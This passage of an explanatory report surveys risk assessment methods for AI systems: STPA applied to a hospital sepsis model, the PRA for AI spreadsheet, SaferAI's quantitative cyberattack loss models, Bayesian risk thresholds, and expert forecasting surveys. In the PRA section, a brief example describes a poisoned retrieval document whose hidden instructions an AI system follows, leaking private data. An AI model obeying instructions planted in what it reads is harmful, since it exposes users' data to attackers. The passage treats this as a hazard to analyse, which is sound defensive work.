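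In the hospital, the vendor controls the model, managers control the alert threshold, and nurses decide when to call a doctor. An unsafe action would be a nurse not calling when a patient is deteriorating. The nurse might believe that a patient without an alert is safe. Managers might also have raised the threshold too far because they receive weekly figures on false alarms but none on missed patients. STPA is good at finding problems like these, which come from missing information or reliance on the model even though everyone is doing their job properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that mistakes of timing may be especially hard to prevent when an AI system acts much faster than the people supervising it.

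STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a team that needs a number must combine it with another method. There is also little evidence that it finds more problems than older methods. Leveson considers the best comparison to be one at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. STPA specialists then analyzed the same design without knowing about the fire. Both teams found many of the same physical faults, but the researchers concluded that the HAZOP results had important gaps. However, this was only one plant, and its HAZOP had already missed a problem, which gave STPA an advantage.

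### Judging, acting and reviewing

Assessors need a criterion for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and they should choose it before they see the results. Some industries use a numerical limit. For example, certain aviation standards require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Another common test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Many teams use a grid that combines severity and likelihood levels to give each hazard a priority.

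No comparable number exists for missed sepsis, so a hospital would probably compare the model with its current practice. In the example with unusual symptoms, staff working alone would miss 50 patients a year, and staff using the model would miss about 8. A hospital could reasonably accept that result and still try to improve on it, as long as the false alarms didn't do more harm than the extra diagnoses prevented.

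One improvement would be to have nurses screen every patient at fixed times, whether or not the model has given an alert. This would make the human check less dependent on the model. A reminder not to trust the model too much would be easier to introduce, but it would rely on tired people remembering it. Any change can create new hazards, and extra screening takes nurses away from other patients, so the team has to repeat the earlier steps.

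The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows why the final step matters. Workers were warming a reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene after replacing its catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction. Everyone believed that the two substances could not react, because tests had once shown this. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson reports that similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites, where special conditions had prevented an explosion.

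An update to a sepsis model is a similar change, because the model may behave differently while its name and screen stay the same. Leveson recommends that assessors write down the assumptions behind their analysis and watch for signs that one no longer holds. For the sepsis model, these would include the software version, the threshold, the usual delay in blood tests and the share of patients missed by the model that staff catch. A hospital also needs someone whose job is to reopen the assessment when one of these changes.

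### Adapting the method to general-purpose AI

Unlike a sepsis model, which does one job, a general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or help plan a fraud. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group, tried to extend the nuclear industry's approach to such systems. They have turned their method into a spreadsheet that guides assessors through each stage.

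The spreadsheet indexes hazards by four aspects of an AI system:

- capabilities, or what the system can do, such as planning
- domain knowledge, for example of biology or computer security
- affordances, meaning the tools, data and connections available to it
- impact domains, the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could affect.

Assessors imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They have to consider harm from competence, such as a model devising a brilliant scam, as well as harm from incompetence, such as a model misreading a blood test. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and point out that ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness mostly detect incompetence. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, since knowledge of computer security, for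 example, is more dangerous in a system with access to other people's computers.

The assessors then trace the path between each hazard and the harm in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system consults a store of documents before it answers. Working forward, the assessors start from the system's ability to add outside documents to the store. An attacker could plant a document that contains hidden instructions, the system could later retrieve it and follow them, and private data could reach the attacker. Working backward, the assessors start from the leak of private data and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. This may reveal other routes that they would have missed by starting with the documents.

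For each path, the assessors choose a severity band and a likelihood band instead of exact figures. The lowest of the six severity bands begins at one death or $10 million in damage, and the others begin at 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 over the assessment period. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

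Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide differences that matter locally. One death among the 4 untreated sepsis patients, or two among the 8 when staff rely on the model, would fall in the lowest severity band. If both outcomes are close to certain, both get risk level 4, even though the second involves twice as many deaths. Scope affects the risk level more. If each of the 731 hospitals that used the second version of Epic's model had one such death in a year, the total would fall in the third severity band, and the risk level would be 7.

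The spreadsheet produces a report card showing the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Using the maximum keeps a long list of minor risks from diluting a serious one, but a system with one risk at level 6 gets the same overall level as a system with thirty such risks. Readers therefore also need the accompanying grid, which counts the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood. The estimates deliberately lean high, because the highest one goes on the card if team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning.

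The method has had little testing so far. Experts from established fields of risk assessment reviewed drafts, and they particularly liked that it breaks scenarios into steps, records uncertainty and works in both directions. They also asked for exercises that would let assessors check their calibration before starting. When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was an alpha version in initial user testing, and its developers planned to publish case studies. The project's website, PRA for AI, listed a detailed assessment of a foundation model among its upcoming additions.

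Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, call the method "robust and defensible". That may be a fair description of its design, but the paper and website contain no evidence of how it performs. The obvious test would be to have several teams assess the same AI system and see whether they find the same hazards and reach similar risk levels. A harder test would be to assess an older model using only what people knew at its release, then compare the results with what went wrong later.

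### When nobody can list the failures

All these methods depend on people being able to describe the system and how it might go wrong. HAZOP needs a normal function against which to identify deviations, FMEA needs parts with known faults, a fault tree needs a top event, and STPA needs a map of who controls what. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues argue that the classical methods fit general-purpose AI poorly.

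Users can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything, so there is no complete list of its normal functions. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from its generators and cables, but they can't divide a neural network into components with known failure rates. New training can change the model's behavior, and a capable model may reach its goal in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing the risks of such a model to analyzing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

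They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they use their four aspects to sample the possibilities broadly. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a sensible way to search, but it can't show when the search is complete. A low score could mean that the system is safe or that the assessors failed to think of a way it could cause harm.

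The history of nuclear power partly justifies using incomplete lists of risks. The Reactor Safety Study also analyzed an accident that had never happened, and according to the NRC's historian, its odds could be realistic only with enough data and imagination. Its list still included the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident. But a reactor, unlike a general-purpose model, keeps the same purpose for decades, and well-understood physics limits what it can do. The comparison therefore supports using these methods to find a general-purpose model's weak points and decide which to fix first. It gives much less support for adding up the listed risks and declaring the total acceptable. Assigning probabilities to the misuse of such models is harder still and requires separate methods.

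Far more of the classical approach still applies to narrow applied systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends assessing risk within a defined operational envelope, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A sepsis model, for example, has one output, a known group of users and a short list of actions that can follow an alert. A team can analyze these with HAZOP or STPA as usual, and use FMEA for the equipment around the model.

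Probabilities are more contentious. Teikari argues that software has no failure probability, because the same program always does the same thing with the same input. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* calls the failure probability of AI systems an open problem, since designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. For a narrow system, a failure rate can be measured in practice despite both objections. Because patients vary even when the program is fixed, a hospital can measure how often the model misses sepsis among its own patients, and it can do so without knowing why. The measured rate applies only while the patients, the data and the software stay much the same. It also may not apply at other hospitals, given how much the performance of Epic's model varied among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

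Many new applied systems fall between these two cases, because companies build them on general-purpose models. An essay marker that accepts only essays, and returns only a suggested grade for a teacher to approve, has functions that a team can list. If pupils can type anything and the system answers them directly, it has most of the hazards of a general chatbot. Telling pupils in the manual to ask only about their essays would not narrow the range of possible uses much, so the developer would have to build the limits into the software and test whether pupils can get around them.

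Smaller organizations may also lack the people for a full analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists probabilistic risk assessment and STPA as example methods for general-purpose AI, but cautions that not every method will suit every developer or deployer. A school that can't spare a team for several weeks could still draw a simple event tree for the essay marker, starting with a wrong grade and asking who would notice. If the only safeguard is a teacher who approves 150 suggested grades in an evening, the school needs to test whether that teacher would catch the error.

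## Putting numbers on the risk of an AI system

A hospital can count how often its sepsis model misses a patient, but nobody can do the same for how often a new general-purpose model will help people commit fraud, because most of those people haven't tried yet. Developers instead have scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, such as writing a convincing email in a bank's name. These scores don't measure how many people would send such emails or how much money they would steal.

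According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, few published risk models explain how AI's skills at cyberattacks might cause harm. One of the first systematic attempts to do so is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The paper describes a six-step method for turning benchmark scores into estimates of annual damage.

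### Four factors multiplied together

The method rests on a simple formula:

Expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × loss per success

An invented example of fraud against a bank's customers shows how it works:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per fraudster per year | 10 | 20 | × 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% | × 1.5 |
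| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | × 1 |
| Expected annual loss | $500,000 | $2.25 million | × 4.5 |

Without AI, the calculation is 100 × 10 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $500,000. With AI, it is 150 × 20 × 0.015 × $50,000 = $2.25 million. The three increases together make the result 4.5 times as large, though no single factor more than doubled.

Keeping the factors separate shows how AI increases the harm. It might attract new fraudsters, let each one work faster, or make their messages more convincing, and each problem calls for a different response. SaferAI's researchers compare the contributions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. When the factors are simply multiplied together, as they are here, each factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. The extra attempts therefore account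 for 46% of the rise, and the other two increases for 27% each.

### The six steps

Assessors first choose which scenarios to study. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep a few that are realistic, have been common and would probably change if attackers had AI. Narrower scenarios are easier to estimate but cover less of the total risk.

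Next, the assessors break each scenario into the four factors, and usually break the chance of success into stages. In the fraud example, 20% of victims might reply, 25% of those might believe the story, and the bank might let 20% of the resulting payments through, which gives 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1%. If AI makes the story more convincing, so that 37.5% believe it, the chance of success rises to 1.5%. The stages also show where a safeguard would help. If the bank let only 10% of the payments through, the expected loss with AI would fall by half. However, too many stages can make the estimates worse, because experts may each imagine a different route to the money and their combined answers may not fit any single crime.

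The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. The researchers base it mostly on past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist checks it. To test this check, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was reading carefully, though the test covered only one reviewer.

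The assessors then pick a benchmark for each factor they expect AI to change. For cyberattacks, the researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They needed tasks they could rank by difficulty, including some that the best models of the time could not solve.

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into changes in the factors. No data directly link a score on Cybench to the number of criminals or their success rate, so the experts have to judge. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they suppose that it is the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that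 range. After a discussion they can revise their answers, as in the Delphi method. The researchers had already tried this with one benchmark and one factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The experts' answers form a curve, so when a new model comes out, assessors can look up its score on the curve without questioning the experts again.

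Finally, the assessors combine the estimates. They turn each expert's answer for a probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1. For amounts of money and other quantities, they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the loss per fraud is most likely $50,000 but could be anywhere from $20,000 to $200,000. The mean is then $70,000, which raises the expected annual loss with AI from $2.25 million to $3.15 million, an increase we would miss if we just multiplied the experts' best guesses.

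A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss, and repeats this many times. The results show a range of losses and how likely each part of the range is, based on the experts' answers.

Murray and colleagues ask experts how unsure they are about average values, so the resulting curve leaves out much of the variation from one year to the next. It is therefore not quite the full curve of possible damage that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. A single enormous fraud could make one year far worse than the curve suggests, and Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such rare disasters separately.

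The method also needs someone who causes the harm, a sequence of steps, and measurable damage. Its developers do not claim it works for bias or for effects on jobs. An essay-marking system that grades some pupils unfairly, for example, involves no attacker, and a wrong grade has no obvious price.

### How uncertainty and correlation widen the answer

Each of the four inputs in the fraud example could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose that $2.25 million is the middle estimate, and that each input has a 90% chance of being between half and twice its stated value. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the annual loss will run from about $560,000 to $9 million.

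The errors may instead have a common cause. If everyone has underestimated how useful the AI is to criminals, the figures for fraudsters, attempts and success will probably all be too low. In the extreme case where all four errors move together, the range runs from about $140,000 to $36 million. The average rises too, from $3.2 million to $9.3 million, because the bad outcomes are much further from the middle than the good ones. (These figures assume that the uncertainty is lognormal, which makes an input as likely to be twice too high as twice too low.)

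SaferAI's method captures some of these connections. Experts estimate each stage of an attack assuming the previous stage succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, which preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. But the method treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, even though a crime that works more often will probably attract more criminals.

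### What the estimates for cyberattacks found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of the nine, it estimated higher losses with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing had the largest proportional increase. Estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increases across the nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers.

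Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates per round. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post presenting the work and answering critics. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

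They used the ransomware scenario to compare the simulated experts with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If three factors are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

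Either group could be wrong, as there is no true value to check against. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable model, even though, according to their instructions, it could do everything the weaker one could.

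In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the fraud example, with a best guess of $50,000, narrowing the range for a loss from $20,000–$200,000 to $40,000–$60,000 would cut the mean from $70,000 to $50,000. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces the risk in these scenarios.

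The estimates assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities despite any safeguards from its developer, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions probably raise the totals, while leaving out rare disasters and entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI makes easiest. The curves also end at the hardest benchmark task. Once models can solve every task, assessors need a harder benchmark and another round of expert estimates.

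### Deciding when a risk has crossed a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize the yes-or-no capability thresholds in frontier developers' safety policies. They find that many thresholds for cyberattacks depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material". Many also compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with people working without AI, so each small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing.

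A few policies have included numbers. The AI company Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's first draft framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but a later version dropped the figure.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables and how they affect one another. Each variable is a node with a few possible states, such as a model being able or unable to run a convincing scam. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Given new evidence about one node, the network updates the probabilities of the others using Bayes' theorem.

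A network with two nodes is enough to show the calculation. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once there is a 40% chance that fraud using its model will cost more than $2 million a year. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can run convincing scams. If it can, the chance of losses above $2 million is 60%, and if it can't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance is:

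0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

The model then passes a test that 80% of capable models pass, along with 20% of the others. The chance that it can run convincing scams rises to:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The chance of large losses becomes 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.37 × 0.1, or about 42%, and the developer has to act. A developer can also use the network to see that it is getting close to the threshold. But the decision depends on figures that somebody had to guess. If the 60% had been 50%, the chance of large losses would have been 35% and the developer would have done nothing.

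Real data can gradually replace some of the guesses. Assessors can treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts a scam's success rate at 10% and the estimate is given the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators then find 5 successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 7 in 50, or 14%.

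SaferAI's researchers also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates, but they model individual attacks against fixed defenses. Jackson and colleagues want to model the wider system, which could include nodes for a better spam filter or more careful bank staff. They use phishing as an example to show how to choose the variables, and don't propose a definitive threshold.

Modeling risk with a Bayesian network has two structural limits. First, the arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so they can't directly represent feedback. For example, when fraud losses grow, banks tighten their checks, which reduces the losses and pushes fraudsters toward other methods. Modelers can represent this by repeating the whole network for each month, but that takes many more estimates. Second, the probability tables grow very quickly. If every variable has three states (low, medium and high),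 a node that depends on two others needs probabilities for 9 combinations. A node that depends on five needs them for 243, and one that depends on ten needs them for 59,049, which is too many for any panel of experts to fill in directly.

Some outcomes may be so bad that no probability of them is acceptable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends deterministic guarantees against those and probabilistic estimates for everything else. In the fraud example, a bank could require a staff member to approve every transfer above $100,000. This would guarantee that no larger sum could leave without a person's approval, however convincing the AI became, although that person could still be fooled.

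### Problems that remain open

Researchers from both approaches have since worked together to list what these methods can't yet do. Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. The participants disagreed about which structure, such as a fault tree, event tree or Bayesian network, best suits each kind of AI risk. When two teams use different structures for the same risk, their results are also hard to compare.

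Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper. An AI system that is good at one stage of a cyberattack is probably good at others. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Estimating every relationship would mean dozens of extra guesses, which could add more error than they remove. This is a good reason to prefer a risk model with few inputs when data are scarce.

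Records of real incidents are incomplete. Victims often keep attacks secret to protect their reputations, and criminals rarely publicize their failures, so success rates are hard to calculate. Reports may also leave out whether the attackers used AI and how it helped them. Sources can differ widely on how much damage the same kind of attack causes.

The baseline is also becoming harder to measure. SaferAI could use data from the few years before criminals widely adopted AI, but as its use becomes routine, researchers will have fewer attacks without AI for comparison. They may then have to recruit volunteers, give only some of them an AI model, and measure the difference in a controlled exercise. These uplift studies can't show how many real criminals would use the model, and they can only test models that already exist.

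The hardest problem is validation, because the worst events these models describe haven't happened. Assessors can check whether small changes to the inputs cause large changes in the result, but a stable answer may still be wrong. Uplift studies can test individual parts of a model, and Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin. They have already predicted that ransomware groups will each launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Others could check this prediction, since the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to prove that AI caused the rise, because defenses and criminal tactics change at the same time.

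### Useful estimates or false precision

SaferAI defends the use of uncertain risk estimates by pointing to nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study made errors, but *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argues that its explicit assumptions let critics identify what was wrong. American regulators later set numerical goals, including less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A developer that predicts a tenfold rise in damage can be proved wrong if losses stay flat, which is hardly possible if it only describes the risk as "significant".

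Fabien, a commenter on the post, objects that experts might do better if they estimated the total damage directly. They could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as criminals rushing toward a profitable attack, or companies spending more on security as their losses grow. He also doubts that agreement on narrow questions means much. If experts agree on every input but disagree about the total, their dispute is over how to combine the inputs, and the organizers have settled it by choosing the formula.

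SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It cites studies from 1988 to 1996 that support breaking estimates into parts, but accepts that they may not apply to AI. It would like to compare the two methods but hasn't yet had the time or money. The objection remains unresolved, and it is serious because the formula leaves out reactions that could easily change the total more than any single input does.

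Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands as a compromise because there is too little history to support exact probabilities. Bands are a more honest way to present a result like the fraud estimate, which ran from $560,000 to $9 million even with independent errors. Assessors still have to decide what to do when an estimate falls near the edge of a band.

The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision. Suppose the bank is choosing between a check that would halve the number of successful frauds and a warning message that would cut it by a tenth. The check prevents five times as much loss whether there are 15 fraudsters or 1,500, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still identify the more effective safeguard. If the bank has instead promised to keep expected losses below $3 million a year, the same error could reverse its decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that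 rough estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

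## Forecasting AI by asking experts

SaferAI gave its experts a formula and asked them to estimate its inputs. There is no agreed formula for when AI will match people at most kinds of work, or for how much it will change society, so researchers often ask experts directly. The procedures differ in whether experts see one another's answers and in how much weight each answer gets.

| Procedure | Do experts see others' answers? | How the answers become a forecast |
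|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | No | Researchers pool them, usually with equal weight |
| Delphi method | Yes, anonymously, between rounds | The median of the last round |
| Cooke's method | Usually not | An average weighted by each expert's score on test questions |
| Tournament with debate | Yes, and they argue about them | The median of each group after the debate |
| Repeated panel | Not while answering | The median of each round, compared over time |

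### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The longest-running series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has carried out four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

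*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents forecast human-level performance in one of two ways. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore whether employers would adopt the machines.

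Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). Both formats produced three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, rising from 0 toward 100% over time, to each person's three points. They averaged all the curves for each calendar year. The averaged curve for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and 2047 became the survey's best-known result.

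### How the analysis moves the date

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the same answers. His first concern was the gamma distribution fitted to each person's answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, shrinking the remaining doubt from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through every point. These matched individual answers much more closely but barely changed the pooled result.

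The method of pooling forecasts matters far more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. In the real data, a minority of very confident people similarly raised the mean in the early years, and a minority of doubters lowered it in later years.

Some statisticians would instead take the geometric mean of the odds, because an ordinary mean barely changes when a small probability gets even smaller. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the estimate from the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails if anyone's probability is 0 or 1, and many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year.

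Adamczewski chose the median and also merged the questions on tasks and occupations:

| Question and pooling method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations comes from his rerun of the original method. Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

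The same survey answers can therefore give a 50% date of 2047 or 2073, depending on how they are combined. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the questions. Merging them prevents journalists from reporting only the earlier date, as he found they usually did, but the merged date is not an exact answer to either question.

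He is much more confident that survey reports should show how far experts disagree. In his analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A policymaker who hears only "2047" or "2073" would not know about this disagreement.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the analysis did. Grace and colleagues found that experts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

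Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about occupations differed from those about tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold back science.

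A smaller change in format also shifted the answers. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those given years and asked for probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. The 2047 date weights the two formats equally, so it combines forecasts of about 2040 and about 2057.

Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. The most natural explanation is that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of.

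Comparisons between years are more informative than any single date, because the wording of the questions stays almost the same. The 50% date for tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even the question format that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined result of 2022.

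Expert surveys can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. The title of the results includes the words "sooner than we thought", but at least one estimate moved later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, it was about 2050. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that the results came out.

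### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. An organizer collects anonymous answers from experts, shows everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, and lets the experts revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organizer takes the median.

Suppose five experts estimate how many US hospitals will use an AI sepsis alert in 2030, and answer 900, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 4,000. The expert who said 4,000 explains that a new insurance rule will reward hospitals that install one. Two others, who had not heard of the rule, raise their estimates from 1,200 and 1,500 to 2,500 and 3,000, which raises the median from 1,500 to 2,500. Anonymity helps because nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or defend an earlier answer in public.

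But the same feedback can produce agreement for bad reasons. An expert who sees that everyone else's estimate is near 1,500 may move toward that number without having learned anything. A narrow range in the last round therefore doesn't show that the forecast is right.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks, conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts from several countries. The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

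This result is hard to interpret. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is far easier to reach. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but a large cyberattack by a capable AI system could count under several headings, and competition partly causes the other dangers. The ranking is probably more useful than the probabilities because it depends less on the threshold for a catastrophe.

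### Cooke's method

Giving every expert equal weight counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to weight experts by how well they do on test questions. The organizer knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

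The true answer then falls into one of four slots. For a well-calibrated expert, the slots should receive about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *N* for the number of questions, the mismatch is:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The organizer converts the mismatch into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score measures how informative the expert's ranges are. A forecast that between 0 and 6,000 hospitals will use an alert, for example, is probably correct but too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

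In a hypothetical example, two experts each answer ten test questions. All ten true answers fall inside the first expert's ranges, five below the middle value and five above it, which gives a calibration score of about 0.55. The second expert is overconfident. Six of the ten true answers fall outside that expert's ranges, three at each end, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative, the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight.

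Such extreme weights make sense only if the test questions require the same skill as the real question. For hospital software, an organizer could ask about last year's adoption figures in other countries. For the date of AGI, the obvious test questions are about recent benchmark scores. Many AI experts already know those scores, and a person who can predict next year's may have no special insight into the 2040s.

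### A tournament with debate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to learn more from disagreement among forecasters. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers would kill much or all of humanity.

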